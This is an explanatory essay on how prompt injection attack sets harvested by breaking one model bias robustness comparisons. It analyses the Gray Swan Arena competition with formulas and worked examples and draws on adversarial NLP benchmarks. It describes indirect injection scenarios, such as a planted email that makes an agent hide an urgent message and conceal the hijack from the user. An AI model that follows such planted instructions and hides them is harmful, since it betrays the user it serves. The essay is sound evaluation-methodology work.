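# Selection bias in prompt injection attack sets harvested by breaking one target model

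## How an injection attack set is harvested from a model

Prompt injection is text that gets an AI system to follow an attacker's instructions. Testers usually measure how well a system resists it by running a collection of attacks and counting how many work. Many of these collections come from earlier attempts, by people or attack programs, to break one particular model, after which the testers kept whatever succeeded. Such a collection is a *harvested set*. It resembles an exam made up only of questions that one student got wrong. That student will tend to do worse on it than the rest of the class, so the result is weak evidence of who knows more. Statisticians call this selection bias, and in prompt injection testing it can affect which vendor's product looks safest.

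Most of the systems under test are *agents*, which are language models connected to tools that let them take actions such as searching a mailbox, opening web pages, running code or placing an order. The model receives both the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email as input, and it is not guaranteed to treat the email as information rather than as instructions.

In a *direct* injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. In an *indirect* injection, the instructions sit in data that the agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a code file. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to *Ignore previous prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) and *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake and colleagues, 2023). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)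 also calls indirect injection "agent hijacking". According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, typical aims are stealing the user's data and running malicious code.

The victim of an indirect injection has done nothing wrong. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, uses this to distinguish it from ordinary jailbreaking, where the user pushes the model to break its rules. Indirect attacks also scale well. Anthropic notes in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that a single text planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes the page, so the attacker doesn't need to pick a victim.

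### What an attack success rate counts

The standard measure is the *attack success rate*, which is the number of attacks that made the model do what the attacker wanted, divided by the number of attacks. The numerator requires a careful definition of success, but the problems with harvested sets begin with the denominator, because it depends on which attacks the tester chose to count.

The same test can produce very different attack success rates, depending on whether the rate counts individual attempts or targets broken at least once. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems, tested 50 agents in an earlier contest. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports a 100% attack success rate from that contest, but also one policy violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. The 100% figure must have a different denominator, and is presumably the share of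 agents or tasks that someone broke at least once. Anthropic reports both kinds of figure together. In one of its coding tests, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios against Claude Opus 5, which ran with extended thinking and no added safeguards. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one successful attempt.

When testers rerun old attacks against a new defence, an attack written for a certain point in the agent's work may never reach that point, because the defended agent takes a different path. Testers then have to choose whether to count that attack. *MetaPI* (2026), a paper on building injection benchmarks out of ordinary agent benchmarks, uses two rates. The "net" rate is $S/N$ and the "effective" rate is $S/(N-U)$, where $N$ is the number of attacks, $S$ the number that succeeded and $U$ the number confirmed never to have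 reached their position. If 10 of 100 attacks succeed and 50 are confirmed never to have reached their position, the net rate is 10% and the effective rate is 20%.

The main choice in harvesting a set is whether to include every attack anyone tried or only the attacks somebody kept. In the competition described below, 8.5% of all attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. When the organisers later ran their collection of kept attacks on the same model, 45% succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues expected this kind of increase because every kept attack had already beaten at least one model.

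Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in general terms, using jailbreaking as its running example. A success rate estimates a probability, and that probability only has a meaning relative to some population of attacks. Two rates can therefore show which system is safer if, first, it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and, second, each rate validly measures its own probability. The paper likens a failure of the first condition to a medical study that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, a flaw that a larger sample would not fix.

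Their framework also distinguishes the *source model*, on which an attacker finds an attack, from the *target model*, on which a tester later runs it. The two can be the same model.

### One harvest, step by step

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena is a large, well-documented example of a harvest. In this three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people attacked 13 models from nine developers. Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI and several AI developers, including Anthropic, which had proposed the competition. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, dates the first round to the last quarter of 2025 and lists further rounds up to August 2026.

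The organisers first wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that use specialised tools (in shopping, healthcare or home automation, for example), 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario specifies an innocent task, where the attacker's text goes, a harmful action the attacker must cause and the criteria for success. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox and has to get the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

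Participants had more information than a real attacker normally has. They could see the whole conversation up to the point of injection, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off the filters that some of them place around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often such attacks happen in practice.

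A participant then picked a scenario and a model, wrote an attack and read the agent's response. Each exchange is an attempt, which the paper calls a "chat". No automatic judge scored attempts at this stage. The participant could revise the attack and try again as often as they liked. Changing the wording until the attack works on that model fits the attack to its source model. All the attempts, including failures, form the *attempt pool*.

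The interface hid the models' names behind aliases, which it shuffled for each participant, and the default choice of model was effectively random. Dziemian and colleagues describe this as a measure against selection bias. It helps keep participants from flocking to a famous or notoriously weak model, but it does not address the later selection, when the organisers decide which attacks to keep.

When an attack looked good, the participant submitted it to be judged by a program, a language model or both. The program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, for example by comparing its tool calls with the expected one. The language model read the agent's visible response and scored it from 0 to 10 on each of the scenario's criteria, and every score had to clear a threshold of 7. The criteria always included concealment, which meant the response could not reveal to the user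 that anything odd had happened. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, seven used only the program and two used only the language model.

The concealment rule excludes many attempts, since an attack that hijacked the agent could still count as a failure if the agent mentioned it to the user. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the program detected the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the language model's check, which gives the 8.5% above. For Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest success rate (0.5%), only about 24% of the attempts that passed the first check also passed the second.

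The organisers then computed a digital fingerprint of each attack and deleted repeats of the same text against the same model in the same scenario. This removed only exact copies, so an attack with one word changed counted as new. Dziemian and colleagues later found a cluster of 63 successful submissions that were minor variations on one template.

Finally, the organisers sampled nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, or fewer where fewer existed, which produced a benchmark of 2,679 attacks. The counts below exclude duplicates, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

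| Stage | Number | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 271,588 | 100% |
| Submissions for judging | 67,634 | 24.9% |
| Successful attacks | 8,648 | 3.2% |
| Attacks in the benchmark | 2,679 | 1.0% |

The benchmark includes about one in a hundred attempts, all of them successful. Most of the excluded attempts, about 204,000, were never judged because participants did not submit them, and the success rate counts these as unsuccessful. That is probably close to correct, since participants were competing for prizes and had every reason to submit what worked, but nobody checked the unsubmitted attempts.

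The organisers could not afford to evaluate each attack more than once per model. Language models don't always respond the same way twice, so an attack recorded as a success might fail if it were run again. Participants could also find a trick on one model and adapt it for another, and the 50 most active users account for roughly 88% of the activity. An attack recorded against one model may therefore have been designed for a different one.

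The failed attempts still exist, but almost no one who reads a score from this benchmark can access them. Gray Swan gave the full competition data to UK AISI and CAISI. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The public got the scenarios, the judging system, and 95 attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen model and on none of the closed models. Dziemian says the rest was withheld to keep the benchmark usable for later evaluations.

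### Why builders keep only the successes

The most obvious reason to test only the kept attacks on every model is the number of agent runs. Running all 271,588 attempts against all 13 models would take about 3.5 million runs, each of which needs judging, whereas the 2,679 kept attacks need about 35,000. Dziemian and colleagues call the larger experiment impractical, which seems reasonable.

The larger experiment would also be mostly uninformative. Roughly 97% of the attempts failed against the model they targeted, and a test made up mostly of failed attacks gives every decent model a score near zero. Benchmark builders already face this problem. Anthropic has retired an older Gray Swan benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because Claude models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases and the benchmark no longer distinguished between models. Its replacement draws on a later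 Arena round with 28 new scenarios. It consists of 1,130 attacks selected because they worked on many models, and keeping only strong attacks makes the test hard enough to be useful.

Harvesting also makes an attack set more realistic than a list of stock attacks written in advance, because real attackers adjust to what a system does. Zou argues that static tests based on such lists create a false sense of security, and CAISI values competitions because human attackers tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences. A harvested set preserves some of that effort in a form that other people can easily rerun.

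A harvested attack set preserves the attackers' effort unevenly, because nobody adapts the attacks once the collection is fixed. The attacks on the source model came from people who watched its responses and worked around its defences. Any other target model faces attacks fitted to a different model. Anthropic warns that a model may do well against a fixed set of known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

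Suppose testers attack an agent from vendor A, keep only the attacks that work, and then run them on both that agent and a rival from vendor B. Even if the two agents are equally robust, A's will tend to look worse, because the testers selected the attacks for working on A's agent, not B's.

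## Why keeping only successful attacks biases the score

How much worse A's agent looks depends on how many of its weaknesses B's agent shares. This is easiest to see by counting with small invented numbers before turning to the general formula.

### Three cases counted by hand

Suppose testers have an attempt pool of 1,000 attacks, and assume for now that each attack either always works on a given agent or never does. The testers harvest a set by keeping the attacks that work on agent A, then run that set on both A and agent B.

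In the first case, 20 attacks break both agents, 30 break only A, 30 break only B, and the other 920 break neither. The two agents are equally robust, since 50 of the 1,000 attacks succeed against each, an attack success rate of 5%. The testers keep the 50 attacks that broke A. On this set, the attack success rate is necessarily 100% for A but only 40% for B, because only 20 of the attacks also break B. A buyer who saw only these scores would think A was two and a half times as vulnerable as B. If the testers had kept the attacks that broke B instead, the scores would be reversed.

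In the second case, 60 attacks break B but not A, instead of 30. In total, 80 attacks now break B (8%) and 50 still break A (5%), so A is the more robust agent. But the harvested set doesn't change, because the testers discarded every attack that failed on A, including the extra ones that break B. The scores therefore stay at 100% for A and 40% for B. Even if all 950 attacks that A resisted broke B, for a true rate of 97%, B would still score 40%.

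In the third case, every attack that breaks A also breaks B. Fifty attacks break both agents and 30 break only B, so the true rates are again 5% for A and 8% for B. All the attacks harvested from A succeed against both agents, so both score 100% and the real difference between them disappears. The ranking can't reverse, though, because no attack works on A and fails on B.

| Attacks that break both / only A / only B | True rate, A and B | Score on A's harvest, A and B | Score on B's harvest, A and B |
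|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 30 / 30 | 5% and 5% | 100% and 40% | 40% and 100% |
| 20 / 30 / 60 | 5% and 8% | 100% and 40% | 25% and 100% |
| 50 / 0 / 30 | 5% and 8% | 100% and 100% | 63% and 100% |

With these all-or-nothing attacks, B's score on A's harvest is the share of A's weaknesses that B also has. A single attack that breaks only A is enough to rank A below B, and that ranking is wrong whenever B has more weaknesses than A. Harvesting from B gives the right order in the second and third cases but greatly exaggerates the gap. In the second case, a true difference of 3 percentage points becomes 75.

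### The general formula

The same attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Let $p_m(a)$ be the chance that attack $a$ succeeds on model $m$ in a single run, and let $\mu_m$ be the average of $p_m(a)$ over the whole attempt pool, failures included. Then $\mu_m$ is model $m$'s expected attack success rate on the full pool.

The testers run each attack once on the source model $s$ and keep it if it succeeds. Attack $a$ therefore enters the harvested set with probability $p_s(a)$, and an attack with a 60% chance of success is 30 times as likely to get in as one with a 2% chance. Model $m$'s expected score on the harvested set is an average of $p_m(a)$ in which each attack counts in proportion to $p_s(a)$:

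$$\text{score}_m = \frac{\sum_a p_s(a)\,p_m(a)}{\sum_a p_s(a)} = \mu_m + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p_s, p_m)}{\mu_s}$$

$\mathrm{Cov}(p_s, p_m)$ is the covariance of the two chances, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if attacks that tend to work on the source also tend to work on model $m$, and negative if they tend to fail there. The second step in the equation only rearranges this definition.

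If $m$ is the source itself, the covariance becomes the variance $\mathrm{Var}(p_s)$, which measures how much the chance of success on the source differs from one attack to another. The source's score when testers run the harvested attacks on it again, its *rerun rate*, is therefore

$$\text{score}_s = \mu_s + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_s)}{\mu_s}$$

Subtracting the score of a rival model $r$ from the source's score gives the gap that a reader of the results would see:

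$$\text{score}_s - \text{score}_r = (\mu_s - \mu_r) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_s) - \mathrm{Cov}(p_s, p_r)}{\mu_s}$$

The first term is the difference in robustness over the whole pool, and the second is the *source bias*, which comes from how the testers chose the attacks. In the first case above, the variance is 0.0475, the covariance is 0.0175 and $\mu_s$ is 0.05, so the source bias is 60 percentage points and accounts for the whole gap. In the second case it is 63 points, which outweighs A's true lead of 3 points. In the third it is 3 points and exactly cancels that lead. These are expected values, and the scores from a small harvest will vary around them.

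Even if the source is the more robust model, it will rank worse whenever the source bias is larger than $\mu_r - \mu_s$. Both the variance and the covariance are divided by $\mu_s$, which is small when few attacks succeed, so a bias of 60 points can outweigh a true difference of a few points.

Evolutionary biologists have used the same algebra for decades. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, shows that selection changes the average of any trait by the covariance between that trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. George Price, after whom the equation is named, wrote that it "applies not only to genetical selection but to selection in general". Here the attacks replace the organisms, an attack's fitness is its chance of success on the source, and the trait is its chance of success on some other model.

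The full Price equation has a second term for changes in the items themselves after selection. In a harvest, this term is zero if nobody edits the kept attacks and the models stay the same. If a vendor updates its model between the harvest and the test, the term is no longer zero, and the score mixes the effects of selection and the update.

Frank also discusses critics who call the equation a tautology. He agrees that it is an identity, true of any selection process, but argues that it is still useful. For harvested attack sets, the equation holds for any pair of models, so researchers have to measure the variance and the covariance to find how large the bias is for a particular pair.

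A harvested set usually raises the rival's score too, through an effect like one found in social networks. The sociologist Scott Feld pointed out in 1991 that people's friends tend to have more friends than they do, because someone with many friends appears on many people's lists. The average number of friends among people's friends is the ordinary average plus the variance divided by the average, which is also the formula for the rerun rate. *Generalized Friendship Paradoxes in Network Science* (2025) gives Eom and Jo's result that friends also have, on average, at least as much of any other attribute that is not negatively correlated with the number of friends. Likewise, the rival's score rises above $\mu_r$ if the attacks that work on the source also tend to work on the rival. The comparison is usually biased against the source because the source's score rises further.

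### When the bias favours the source

The source bias is negative, and so favours the source, if the covariance is larger than the source's variance. Frank rewrites the covariance as a regression slope multiplied by a variance, which makes this condition easier to interpret. Let $\beta$ be the slope of a straight line fitted to the attacks, with their chance of success on the source along the horizontal axis and their chance on the rival along the vertical axis. Then

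$$\text{source bias} = (1 - \beta)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_s)}{\mu_s}$$

The set is biased against the source if each extra percentage point of success on the source goes with less than one extra point on the rival. There is no bias if it goes with exactly one point, and the set favours the source if it goes with more than one. This last case requires the chances of success to vary more between attacks on the rival than on the source. That is most likely when the source is robust and even the best attacks only sometimes succeed, while those attacks work nearly every time on a weaker rival.

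Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 attacks never work on either model, and that each of the other 50 works 20% of the time on the source and 80% of the time on the rival. The true success rates are then 1% on the source and 4% on the rival. The testers keep about 10 attacks, which succeed 20% of the time on the source and 80% on the rival. The kept attacks rank the two models correctly but widen the gap between them from 3 percentage points to 60.

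The bias can also make the less robust model look safer. Suppose those 50 attacks stay the same, but each of the other 950 now works 5% of the time on the source and still never works on the rival. Across all 1,000 attacks, the success rate is 5.75% on the source and 4% on the rival, so the source is less robust. The testers keep about 57 attacks, most of them weak ones that happened to succeed. When they rerun these, about 8% succeed on the source and about 14% on the rival, which makes the source look safer.

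None of this can happen if every attack always works or always fails, as in the three cases above. It also can't happen if the testers skip the rerun and give the source a score of 100%, since no rival can then score higher. If they do rerun the attacks, it could realistically happen. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks from the Gray Swan competition, those that had broken the most robust model worked on each of the other models at rates of 44% to 81%.

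### Luck

An attack can end up in a harvested set because it works often or because it happened to work the one time it was tried. Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks once each on model A and keep the ones that succeed. If 950 of the attacks have a 2% chance of working and the other 50 have a 60% chance, the testers can expect to keep 19 weak attacks and 30 strong ones. All 49 worked when the testers collected them. On a rerun, about 18 of the strong attacks and almost none of the weak ones will work again, so the success rate falls from 100% to about 38%.

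The drop from 100% to 38% is due to luck. The gap between 38% and the 4.9% that A would score over the whole pool is a real effect of selection. The relative size of the two effects depends on how much the attacks differ in their chance of success. If all 1,000 had the same 5% chance, the testers would keep about 50, only about 5% of those would work again, and the harvested set would be no harder than the pool it came from.

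Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, describe it as the tendency for extreme measurements to be followed, in the same subjects, by measurements closer to the population average. They warn that researchers are likely to mistake this for an effect of treatment in studies without a control group. *Implementation Science Workshop*, which concerns patients who use unusually large amounts of health care, explains that a measured value combines a true value with chance. If the measured value is extreme, the chance element was probably extreme too, and it is unlikely to be so again.

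*Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* describes a close medical parallel to harvesting. Patients whose symptoms fluctuate tend to seek help when they feel worst, so at enrolment they look sicker than they usually are and later seem to recover. A study that admits only patients above some severity score can produce the same effect. Similarly, a harvest admits only attacks that succeeded on the source, and the source's recorded 100% corresponds to the severity measured at enrolment. The rival's score contains no such inflation because nobody selected the attacks based on their results against it.

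When a recorded 100% is compared with a rival's fresh score, the gap therefore includes luck as well as source bias. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 attacks were strong against A and 950 were weak. Suppose the same numbers hold for B, with 20 attacks strong against both, so the two models are equally robust. B's expected score on A's harvest is about 17%, which makes the recorded gap 83 percentage points. Luck accounts for 62 of those points, and a rerun on A would remove them. The other 21 come from the source bias in the formula and would remain after the rerun.

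Retries let more weak attacks into the set by luck. An attack with chance $p$ succeeds at least once in $K$ tries with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, which is about 18% for a 2% attack and ten tries. If attackers tried each of the 1,000 attacks up to ten times and kept every one that worked at least once, the harvested set would grow from 49 attacks to about 224, most of them weak, and the rerun rate would fall from 38% to about 15%. The general formula still applies, but the chance of keeping an attack replaces $p_s(a)$ as the weight.

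Chouldechova and colleagues show how much repeated sampling alone can raise the success rate. They took 160 prompts from an earlier jailbreaking study and ran each one, unmodified, 50 times on Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, with a setting that makes the output highly random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. The earlier study had reported 31% for single attempts on that model, although it used a different judge. A harvest of every prompt that succeeded at least once would have included most of the set, and many of those prompts would presumably fail on a given rerun.

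Auctions have a similar problem called the "winner's curse", in which the highest bid often comes from whoever overestimated the prize the most. An attacker who tries many wordings and submits the one that did best is also likely to overestimate how well it works.

### Filtering on weaknesses that only the source has

Even if testers rerun every kept attack on A many times and discard those that succeeded by luck, the remaining attacks may still exploit quirks of A that B doesn't share, such as a format that A tends to treat as a command. This is *filtering*. The three cases isolate it from luck because their attacks worked every time.

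The filtered results still describe A accurately, so a vendor that wants to repair its own model can use the attacks. Filtering causes a problem only when someone compares A's score with B's. Testers could eliminate the effect by running the whole attempt pool on both models, including attempts that failed against A, because the pool contains attacks that exploit B's own weaknesses as well as A's.

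Filtering doesn't require writing new attacks. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies an algorithm that removes questions from an existing language test if they are easy for a chosen model. The remaining questions are unchanged, so any extra disadvantage for that model comes from selection.

Selection can also work in a model's favour. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a medical safety benchmark for language models in Japanese, includes only harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer. The paper notes that this could give those families an advantage, since these questions trigger their refusals. In the formula, the weight on each question would then rise with the chance that a model refuses, which reverses the sign of the covariance term.

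If a judge wrongly counts some failed attacks as successes, the harvested set will include attacks that don't exploit any weakness in the target. Suppose 30 of 1,000 attacks work and the judge recognises all 30, but also wrongly passes 1% of the other 970. The testers then keep about 40 attacks, about a quarter of which never worked. Even a 1% error rate has this large an effect because failed attacks far outnumber successful ones in the pool.

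These errors add to the source bias if the judge makes them more often on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true success rate of 50% and a judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of errors on each, the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a jailbreaking study whose judges frequently mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response, a mistake they rarely made with other models. A harvest from such a model would collect attacks that trigger the judge's mistake. Rerunning the attacks with the same judge wouldn't help much, because the model would probably behave the same way and the judge would make the same error.

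### Attackers who adapt to the source

The formula assumes that the 1,000 attacks existed before anyone chose a source model. In most harvests, attackers revise their attempts against the source as they go, so the pool of attempts also depends on the source. This is *adaptation*. In its counterpart in language testing, which Phang and colleagues treat separately from filtering, people write questions while a model answers them, with immediate feedback and an incentive to make it fail.

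Chouldechova and colleagues define a jailbreaking method as a process that takes a source model, a set of prompts and a judge, and produces a set of attacks. The same method can produce different attacks when the source model changes. The rates $\mu_s$ and $\mu_r$ are averages over a pool that attackers fitted to $s$, so the difference between them is not a neutral measure of which model is more robust.

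In the first case above, A and B were equally robust, at 5% each. Suppose an attacker notices a trick that works only on A and adds 100 slight variations of it, all of which break A and none of which break B. The pool now has 1,100 attacks, of which 150 break A (13.6%) and 50 break B (4.5%). On A's harvest, B's score falls from 40% to 13%. Keeping the failed attacks doesn't solve this, because A still looks three times as vulnerable as B over the full pool, and the formula counts the 9-point difference as real robustness.

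Dziemian and colleagues' results show signs of this behaviour. Successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, but for several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise became steeper somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. The researchers suggest that participants may have found effective strategies at that point and then reused them.

Adaptation can also make the rival look worse. Some participants in the competition may have reworked a trick from one model for the next, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that this may have made attacks seem to carry over better than they do. In the formula, an attack already adjusted to work on both models raises the covariance and shrinks the source bias. Adaptation to a single source most likely increases the bias against that source, but adaptation across several models could reduce it, and we can't tell from the formula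 alone which effect is larger.

Adaptation is a problem only when testers carry attacks from one model to another. The comparison is fair if people adapt their attacks to each model separately, with similar skill and effort. The competition came fairly close to this. Most models faced between 130 and 160 participants, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's number of attackers and its attack success rate. This supports comparing success rates from the live competition, where participants aimed their attempts at the model being tested.

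## What adversarially built language benchmarks showed

Language researchers encountered this problem before security testers did. Between 2018 and 2021, they built tests of reading and common sense from questions that a particular model got wrong, and some measured how unfair such tests were to that model. The models are now obsolete, and the largest had about 1.5 billion parameters. The experiments are still useful because many also include an ordinary test, which shows how the models compared without this selection.

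Researchers began looking for questions that models couldn't answer because existing benchmarks had become too easy, even though the models still failed on simple examples outside them. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the creators of GLUE, a collection of language tasks, thought solving it was beyond the methods of the day, but models saturated it within a year. According to *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021), the organisers of GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, had to leave out most of the tasks people submitted because Google's BERT model already did at least as well on them as a majority vote of human workers.

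In this literature the source model is called the *adversary model*, and a question it gets wrong corresponds to a successful attack. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes filtering an existing dataset for such questions from having people write new ones against the model, which also lets the writers adapt to it.

### Filtering an existing dataset

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first method with 113,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives the caption of a moment in a video and four possible endings, and only the real next caption is correct. Text-generation software wrote the wrong endings, which often contain accidental clues called *artifacts*. The researchers therefore used a group of models to find and replace the wrong endings that were easy to spot.

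The follow-up, *HellaSwag* (2019), used stronger models for the same job. In each round, the program splits the data at random, trains a model on one part and uses it to find easy wrong endings in the other. Because the split changes every round, the final set is hard however a later user divides it. People then check the endings and remove any "wrong" ones that seem realistic.

AFLite, a cheaper algorithm from *WinoGrande* (2019), doesn't need a stock of spare endings and trains the large model only once. It works as follows:

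1. Train the source model on a small part of the data. Then use it to convert every other question into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, which represents the question as the model processes it.
2. Split the questions at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on the embeddings in one part and have it answer the questions in the other.
3. For each question, calculate the share of these answers that are correct. This is its predictability score.
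4. Remove the questions with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as each score is at least some threshold, such as 0.75.
5. Repeat until a round finds too few questions to remove, or until the dataset has shrunk to the desired size.

WinoGrande trained a version of Facebook's RoBERTa model on 6,000 of about 53,000 questions, discarded those 6,000, and filtered the rest.

Luck matters less here than in a harvest that keeps any attack after one success. With 64 classifiers and a threshold of 0.75, a question is kept only if more than 16 of them get it wrong. But all the classifiers use the same model's embeddings, so they share whatever quirks that model has.

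*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) presents AFLite as a way to clean datasets by removing examples with artifacts, including artifacts nobody had noticed before. It also reports that models trained on the filtered data did better on other datasets. Ranking models is a different aim, and the paper's results don't establish whether a filtered test compares two models fairly.

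### Writing questions to fool a model

The best-known set of the second kind is ANLI, which Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) describe in *Adversarial NLI*. It tests *natural language inference*, where a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither. Writers received a passage and one of these three labels, and had to write a statement that fitted the label and that another person would classify correctly but the model would not.

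ANLI was collected in three rounds. The source model was BERT-Large in the first round and a group of RoBERTa-Large models, with extra training on the data from earlier rounds, in the second and third. By the later rounds, fewer than one attempt in ten led to a confirmed mistake. ANLI was intended to challenge even future models, which assumes that questions hard for RoBERTa would also be hard for its successors.

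AdversarialQA, Bartolo and colleagues' dataset, allows a more direct check because it has three parts, each with its own source model. BiDAF is the oldest and weakest, followed by BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. A worker read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer, and the model answered the same question. If the two answers overlapped by more than 40% on a standard measure of shared words, the model's answer counted as correct and the worker tried again. Workers beat BiDAF 59% of the time, BERT 47% and RoBERTa 44%. The researchers kept 12,000 questions that beat each model.

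Dynabench turned this approach into a public platform. Facebook AI Research built it with several universities, and some of its creators had worked on ANLI and AdversarialQA. They wanted to address the problem of benchmarks that saturate quickly, contain artifacts and give high scores to models that fail in practice. Dynabench would therefore collect new questions in each round against the best current models instead of using a fixed test. Its main measure is the share of all questions written that cause a model error confirmed by other people. At publication this ranged from 33% for inference to 44% for hate speech detection, although Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing tasks, since the models and interfaces differed. Because the measure includes unsuccessful questions, it resembles the attack success rate in a live competition more than a score on a harvested set.

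Kiela and colleagues acknowledged that the questions might depend too heavily on the source model, and suggested using several different architectures at once if that became a problem. They also conceded that nobody can account for models that don't exist yet. But they pointed out that scores on ANLI did not differ dramatically between models, and took this as a sign that the problem was not necessarily big so far.

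### Eighteen models filter the same tests

Phang and colleagues then tested the effect of the source model on a much larger scale. They filtered four existing datasets with each of 18 source models and scored all 18 models on every version. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test inference, and the other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Earlier work had filtered the training data too. To isolate the effect on evaluation, Phang and colleagues trained AFLite's simple classifiers only on training questions and applied the removal rule separately to the test questions. They also trained the scored models separately from the copies used for filtering, and averaged over three training runs and three filtering runs.

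In most cases, the filters removed more than half of the test questions in the first round. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering by the strongest source model, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa. Random guessing among MNLI's three labels would score about 33%. SNLI scores also fell close to chance, but on the two common-sense tests most models stayed well above chance even under the strongest filters.

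The ranking of the models changed with the source model, most severely on MNLI and SNLI under strong filters. On the common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order also varied. A buyer comparing two similar models could therefore get different answers depending on which third model had done the filtering.

Phang and colleagues then examined how models ranked on tests filtered by copies of themselves. All but the weakest models ranked several places lower than on the full test, and none ranked higher. The copy that filtered the questions and the copy that answered them were trained separately for the task and shared only the underlying pretrained model, so at least part of the disadvantage comes from weaknesses that survive retraining.

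The researchers point out that some of the reshuffling may be noise. When a strong filter removes nearly every question that models can answer, their scores all fall towards chance and bunch together. On MNLI and SNLI, the scores were between about 35% and 45%. If 1,000 questions remain, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, but 18 models spread over ten points are only about 0.6 points apart on average, so chance alone can move a model several places in the ranking.

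The self-filtering result points to a bias against the source rather than noise. If filtering had only shuffled the ranking, models near the top would mostly have fallen and models in the lower half would mostly have risen, but none did rise.

Filtering also selected questions whose correct answers were in doubt. Five people had labelled each test question in MNLI and SNLI, and a question was included only if at least three labels matched, so agreement was never below 60%. Agreement averaged 88.5% on the full MNLI test, about 91% on the questions removed in the first round, and 73.2% on those that survived the strongest filter. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Mislabelling probably contributes, because the filter keeps questions that a model appears to get wrong, including mislabelled ones it answered correctly.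 As a model makes fewer real mistakes, bad labels account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes.

They repeated the comparison on the human-written sets. On the second and third rounds of ANLI, most models scored near chance and the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large, the source model for those rounds, scored markedly below chance. A model that can't answer the questions should still get about a third of them right. It would do clearly worse only if someone had chosen the questions because it, or a model much like it, gets them wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the Dynabench paper's reassuring view of ANLI.

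Phang and colleagues draw only cautious conclusions from the human-written sets. Only two of their 18 models had served as source models for such sets, and neither was among the strongest. The models were also fairly similar in design, and the study left out large text generators such as GPT-3. It also did not examine what the surviving questions were like. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had begun to do this for ANLI in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, which labels ANLI's questions by type of reasoning.

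### How the source model changes a comparison

Bartolo and colleagues' three-part dataset shows the bias on a smaller scale but more directly. Each source model necessarily scores 0% on its own questions when only exact answers count. The researchers therefore retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. These copies scored between about 11% and 20% on the questions the originals had got wrong. Some of the weaknesses the workers had found were therefore quirks of one training run rather than of that type of model.

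The table below gives the share of exact answers for models retrained only on ordinary questions. BERT's score on its own set is somewhat higher in this table than in the retraining experiment, presumably because the training settings differed.

| Model tested | Questions that fooled BiDAF | Questions that fooled BERT | Questions that fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 11.6% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
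| BERT | 46.4% | 24.4% | 17.3% |
| RoBERTa | 48.9% | 31.3% | 16.1% |

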